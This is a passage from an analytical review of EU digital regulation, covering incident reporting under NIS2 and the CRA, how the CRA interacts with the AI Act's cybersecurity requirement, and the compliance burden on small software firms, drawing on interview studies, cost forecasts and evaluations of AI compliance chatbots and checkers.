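Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti (2025) analyse incident reporting under NIS2 and the CRA in *From Cyber Security Incident Management to Cyber Security Crisis Management*. They exclude data protection and do not discuss AI incidents or Article 73 of the AI Act.

Ruohonen and colleagues repeat an existing criticism that the EU has not explicitly synchronised the reporting duties in its different laws. NIS2 covers organisations that operate critical services, while the CRA covers manufacturers. After a manufacturer reports a severe incident, a CSIRT or ENISA should presumably warn the organisations that use the product, but they find it unclear how this will work. They also find it hard to separate actual incidents from potential ones, because both laws include events that could cause harm but have not yet done so.

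They worry that short deadlines and penalties will lead firms to report "eagerly and possibly incautiously". They call for research on report quality, the rate of false alarms, and whether guidelines and a systematic format would help. They also say that the laws do not specify what firms should report, but this is too strong, since the paper itself lists items such as severity, impact and root cause. The remark is more persuasive as a complaint that there is no common format.

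In his paper with Timmers, Ruohonen raises the opposite concern, that vendors may report too little if they decide for themselves what to report. The duty to report an exploited vulnerability depends on "reliable evidence", and the CRA does not settle whose evidence counts. Under-reporting is also risky for vendors, because public authorities have their own monitoring systems and could later show that an attack had occurred. Both concerns are plausible, since firms might over-report out of caution or fail to report through carelessness. Neither paper has data on actual reports, because the CRA's reporting duty began only in September 2026.

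### Progress towards a single reporting point

The CRA provides for a common platform, run by ENISA, for manufacturers' reports under that law. A broader reporting point is still only a proposal in the Digital Omnibus, a package separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's original text of November 2025 would have sent reports under the GDPR, NIS2 and several other laws through one entry point, but it did not include reports under Article 73 of the AI Act.

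EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the position includes a new approach to cybersecurity and data incidents. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that the Council was about to start talks with the European Parliament and the Commission. *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that the Parliament's negotiations were paused because of divisions within its largest political group.

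### How the CRA can satisfy part of the AI Act

Legislators have already removed some duplication from the security requirements, unlike the reporting duties. Under Article 12 of the CRA, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities meet the CRA's essential requirements, and the EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The provider of the hiring tool can therefore use one set of security measures for both laws.

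Because of the third condition, this is not automatic. Article 15 covers attacks specific to AI, such as corrupting the training data or designing inputs that make the model err. A team that tested only passwords, interfaces and software components would have no evidence about these attacks, so it would also need to test the ranking model.

The rule is also limited to cybersecurity. Accuracy and robustness appear in the same article of the AI Act, but the provider has to demonstrate them separately, along with data governance, human oversight and the other high-risk requirements. The rule does not cover tools outside the CRA's scope, such as pure cloud services, and it does not merge the incident reports. The AI Act's conformity assessment procedure is the default, but some products that the CRA classes as important or critical must follow the CRA's procedure for their cybersecurity requirements.

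Standards for the two laws come from separate programmes, according to Nannini and colleagues, and the AI Act's standards on cybersecurity and bias were both still drafts in early 2026. A provider that starts now can organise its evidence around the CRA's requirements, but it has to decide for itself which additional model tests would satisfy Article 15.

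## What compliance demands of small firms

Programmers in a firm of twenty people may have to answer unsettled legal questions themselves, such as which tests would satisfy Article 15, while a large provider can pass them to its lawyers and security staff. Ruohonen's main study of this problem predates the AI Act and concerns the GDPR. In *The General Data Protection Regulation*, Hjerppe, Ruohonen and Leppänen (2019) redesigned the software architecture of one Finnish small or medium-sized enterprise (SME), which the EU defines as a firm with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets.

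### A Finnish software firm under the GDPR

The company builds software for customers, runs the services on its own infrastructure and often maintains them. The three researchers combined grounded theory, which builds an explanation from the material, with design science, in which researchers make something and evaluate it. They studied the company's existing architectures and design documents, earlier Finnish data protection law and government security guidance. They also talked to some customers, and a law firm advised on a few non-technical questions. Colleagues reviewed the code and design choices, and the company tested the changes.

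They first listed nine practical constraints on the company, then derived nine requirements from the GDPR, including consent control, traceability, erasure and knowing where data are physically stored. The new architecture keeps the data that directly identify people in one core module. Before using a record, the module checks one service for the person's consent and another for any restriction on processing.

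A user who wants her data erased files a request through an interface that all the company's projects can share, and an administrator approves or declines it. The core module then broadcasts the approved request to every service that holds data about her, so each can delete its part. A central log records what happened but contains no sensitive personal data. The developers also labelled every place in the code that handles personal data so an automated tool can find them all.

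Hjerppe and colleagues found that "relatively simple changes" to the existing architectures were enough. But they left out the largest projects. They also left out the older systems that needed a substantial redesign, which the company patched more cheaply instead. They argue that the design complies with the GDPR but did not test whether a regulator would agree, and they don't report how many hours the changes took or how much they cost.

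### Which constraints carry over to the AI Act

The right-hand column below applies the nine constraints to the AI Act and is not Ruohonen's own view.

| Constraint in 2019 | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|
| Varied customers, old and new | Yes. The customer's purpose can decide the risk class: a ranking component is high-risk in recruitment but usually not in a web shop |
| Dependence on particular technologies | Yes, and more strongly if the firm builds on another company's model and cannot see how that company trained it |
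| Projects of very different sizes, some only a month long | Yes. A one-month high-risk project needs a technical file just as a three-year one does |
| Investment that must pay off across customers | Partly. Projects can share templates and logging code, but not test results |
| Many servers, including test copies of live data | Partly. It matters for logs and for deleting sensitive data after bias correction |
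| Older systems in need of updates | Less. A system already on the market escapes the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly |
| Reusable modules | Partly. A firm can isolate personal data in a module, but retraining a model can change all its outputs |
| Maintenance and support, with separate roles for staff and customers | Yes. Logging, human oversight and monitoring after sale all continue through the product's life |
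| Personal data spread through the architecture | Less directly. The nearest equivalent is recording which dataset trained which version of the model |

The business constraints at the top of the table carry over most clearly to the AI Act. Hjerppe and colleagues thought the media had paid too much attention to such constraints, and that infrastructure and engineering were arguably more important when a firm implemented the GDPR. Business constraints may be the more important ones under the AI Act, because much of the compliance work is gathering evidence about a particular system.

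For the same reason, their encouraging result carries over less well than their constraints do. The Finnish company could build a function for erasure requests once and reuse it. A firm that makes high-risk tools for five customers can reuse its logging component, but for each tool it has to assess the risks, examine the training data and measure the accuracy.

Contract work can also make the client the provider. An employer that commissions a CV-ranking tool and puts it into service under its own name is the provider, even if it has no engineers. The software firm would probably still do much of the compliance work, because only it knows how the tool works. Its contract would have to specify who pays for that work.

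### What companies report

Companies seem to find the Act's data requirements harder than its paperwork. In *AI Act high-risk requirements readiness*, Wagner, Gupta and colleagues (2024) studied a company that makes network video products for the security industry, through six interviews with its staff and three with independent experts. The company had established practices for technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. The main open problems were data quality and governance, followed by accuracy, robustness and, despite the existing practices, cybersecurity. Respondents also found it especially hard to monitor systems after sale and to explain individual decisions to the people affected.

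The interviewees were nevertheless positive about the Act. They valued the certainty it gave them for planning and the chance to be seen as trustworthy, though they expected a high workload and were unsure of the law's scope.

Wagner, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AI Act high-risk AI compliance challenge and industry impact*, extended this work to six companies and three experts, with 16 respondents in total. They ranked the high-risk requirements by perceived difficulty and identified four factors that affect it: industry and brand values, existing regulation, experience with AI, and company size. Because size is only one of these factors, a small medical software firm that is used to audits might be better prepared than a large retailer. Practitioners made strong arguments for and against the Act, and were very positive about voluntary codes of conduct that would apply the high-risk requirements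 to other systems.

Interviewees in a German study were more worried about small firms, and thought that SMEs carried a disproportionate burden. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) conducted 15 interviews with companies and civil society organisations and held a workshop with 15 participants. Julia Hoxha, who runs the health technology company Zana Technologies, said that a start-up entering a high-risk field has to hire a chief technology officer and a regulatory officer "from day one". Some companies avoided high-risk systems even when they lost business as a result, and some customers were turning to large vendors because they thought their products were more likely to comply. One interviewee complained that firms that took the Act seriously were at a disadvantage to those that ignored it, since no authority was enforcing it yet.

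The same interviewees broadly supported the Act, and Hacker and colleagues concluded that the overlap between EU laws was a bigger obstacle than the Act. The sample may lean towards firms that want lighter rules, because the German AI Association, a trade body, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. The interviews also ended before the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems.

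Other firms may report no burden because they have not started complying. In *How Do Companies Manage the Environmental Sustainability of AI?* (2025), ten of eleven company interviewees either did not know the Act or had taken no specific steps to comply. That study was about environmental sustainability, so it is only indirect evidence of how ready firms were for the high-risk requirements.

More recent evidence suggests that firms that know the Act still lack procedures for complying with it. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, interviewed ten experts, half of them academics, and surveyed 15 practitioners. Participants considered the Act highly relevant, but their organisations often had no structured way to record legal duties, pass changes on to projects or trace the evidence. The sample is too small to estimate how common this is.

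As with the CRA, the extra work depends on what a firm already does. In *The effects of recent EU regulations on software development*, a master's thesis based on interviews at one company, Tynys (2025) found that recent EU laws mostly make existing good practice compulsory and repeat similar requirements. Tynys warns that without coordination, different teams solve the same problem separately. A very small firm may avoid this duplication, but it is less likely to have formal practices already.

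### Why fixed costs weigh more on a small firm

Some compliance costs barely depend on how many products a firm sells. Someone has to learn the Act, set up procedures and follow changes in the law, whether the firm has one high-risk system or twenty. If these fixed costs are *F*, each system adds *v*, and the firm has *n* systems, the average cost per system is

*F* / *n* + *v*

The best-known figures in euros are forecasts from 2021. The European Commission expected the requirements to cost a provider €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The study supporting its impact assessment estimated that a new quality management system (the documented procedures a provider uses to keep its products compliant) would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain.

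On the lowest of these estimates, excluding annual maintenance, a firm with one high-risk system would pay €202,000, more than the system is worth. A firm with twenty would pay €18,650 per system, about 11% of each system's value. A company that already runs a quality management system, as many medical device makers do, would pay much less than a company of the same size without one.

These forecasts predate the final text of the Act by three years, and nobody can yet check them against a full year of compliance because the high-risk duties have not begun. The interview studies describe perceived difficulty and effort rather than spending. A firm may find a requirement hard to understand but cheap to meet, or the reverse.

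Compliance also takes up management time in small firms. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) points out that SMEs have no legal department to take over many of the compliance tasks, so responsibility falls on management. *Design of a Quality Management System* (2024) raises the concern that only large technology companies will have the resources to develop high-risk systems, and that smaller ones will leave Europe or avoid such products. The interviews by Hacker and colleagues support the second prediction for some firms, though they cannot show how many.

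Technical standards could reduce the fixed cost. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains that a provider that follows the standards under the Act is presumed to meet the legal requirements. It would then have less need to pay for its own interpretation of words such as "appropriate". But small firms have struggled to influence these standards. Lai and colleagues summarise an earlier study of 23 organisations, in which the obstacles included high costs, tight deadlines and uneven participation in standards committees, particularly for start-ups and SMEs.

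### Can software replace some of the legal advice?

Preparing Annex IV's technical file requires both legal and engineering knowledge, and a small firm may have to pay for legal help. Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying software compliance*, quote hourly rates of €20 to €150 in Austria and €65 to €125 in Germany, and treat these as a lower bound. The rates come from a 2016 remuneration study, so they are a poor guide to what an AI Act specialist would charge now.

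Sovrano and colleagues tested whether AI tools could find gaps in draft documentation before a lawyer saw it. They turned the Act's documentation requirements into a questionnaire and prepared draft files for two open-source systems, one for assessing credit and one for estimating medical expenses. ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scored how well the drafts answered each question. A second tool, DoXpert, retrieved the relevant passages and used ChatGPT only to paraphrase them. Three legal experts judged the same material. ChatGPT alone did poorly, especially on longer documents, while DoXpert's scores correlated moderately with the experts' judgements. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so ChatGPT's poor result is weak evidence about current models.

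In *TESSA*, Sillberg, Kemell and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot to guide SMEs through the Act, using a newer model, the GPT-5 version available in January 2026. They put 100 questions to it and to ordinary ChatGPT with the same model. A lawyer judged that 71% of the chatbot's answers matched the expected ones, compared with 70% for ordinary ChatGPT. The chatbot's special instructions and legal sources made almost no difference on this measure.

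A preliminary assessment with the help of a language model had produced higher figures, 90% and 83%. Sillberg and colleagues also found that both systems gave very consistent answers when asked again. A small firm therefore cannot check an answer by repeating the question, because the chatbot may repeat its mistake.

Many small firms will start with a free online compliance checker. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve of these tools. Ten covered the Act's prohibitions and its rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Only four or five covered each of the high-risk requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers, including the European Commission's own checker, covered none of these articles.

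Tao and colleagues measured whether a tool dealt with an article, not whether its legal conclusions were correct. They still found clear errors. Depending on its underlying model, one chatbot classified the same system as either prohibited or high-risk. None of the twelve tools checked whether the user's description was complete or consistent.

The researchers also ran six scenarios, including a CV-screening tool, through eight questionnaires and analysed the 48 resulting reports. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained hedging words such as "may". Of the 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave no practical instruction. Some of the hedging is justified, because the answer can depend on facts the checker does not have. Tao and colleagues recommend the checkers only for initial orientation. A provider of recruitment software could use one to learn that its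 product is probably high-risk, but would get little help with the work that follows.

### Relief for smaller providers

The AI Act includes several concessions to small firms. Under Article 62, member states must give SMEs priority access to regulatory sandboxes, offer training and advice, and help them take part in standardisation. Fees for conformity assessment must reflect a firm's size. Article 11 lets SMEs use a simplified form for the technical documentation. This shortens the file, but the firm must still carry out the tests the file describes.

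A sandbox is a programme in which a provider develops and tests a system under a regulator's supervision. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, argue that sandboxes reduce legal uncertainty, because regulators help participants identify risks and produce documents that speed up the later conformity assessment. Participants who follow the agreed plan are also protected from fines. Spain has already opened a sandbox for high-risk systems. Sandboxes help only firms that obtain a place and can spare staff to take part.

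Eguiluz and colleagues go further and argue that regulation supports innovation by giving firms legal certainty and earning consumers' trust. They rely largely on comparisons with aviation and medicines. These comparisons show that strict rules and technical progress can coexist, but not that a firm with ten employees could afford to comply with the same rules as a large manufacturer.

Two other concessions affect costs more directly. As enacted in 2024, Article 63 let microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, use a simplified way to meet parts of the quality management requirement, which was the largest item in the 2021 forecast. Maximum fines are also lower for SMEs. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for an SME. An SME with a turnover of €5 million would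 therefore face a maximum fine of €150,000.

In its November 2025 Digital Omnibus on AI, the Commission proposed extending the simplified quality management rules to all SMEs and giving some SME privileges to somewhat larger firms. The postponement in the final law applies to providers of every size. It gives a small recruitment software firm until December 2027 to prepare, which is most useful if the missing standards arrive well before then. Firms that prepared early have already paid for some of their own legal interpretation.

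Most small software firms will never face the high-risk requirements. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment assumed that 5% to 15% of AI systems would be high-risk, and software without AI falls outside the Act. The law firm CMS gives spam filters and AI-enabled video games as examples of minimal-risk systems. Firms that make such products mainly have to work out which risk class their product belongs to, which is also the task the free checkers cover best.

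The low average does not help a start-up whose only product ranks job applicants, because its whole business is high-risk. Classification can also take time. One adviser interviewed by Hacker and colleagues said uncertainty about the risk class affected product development and sales.
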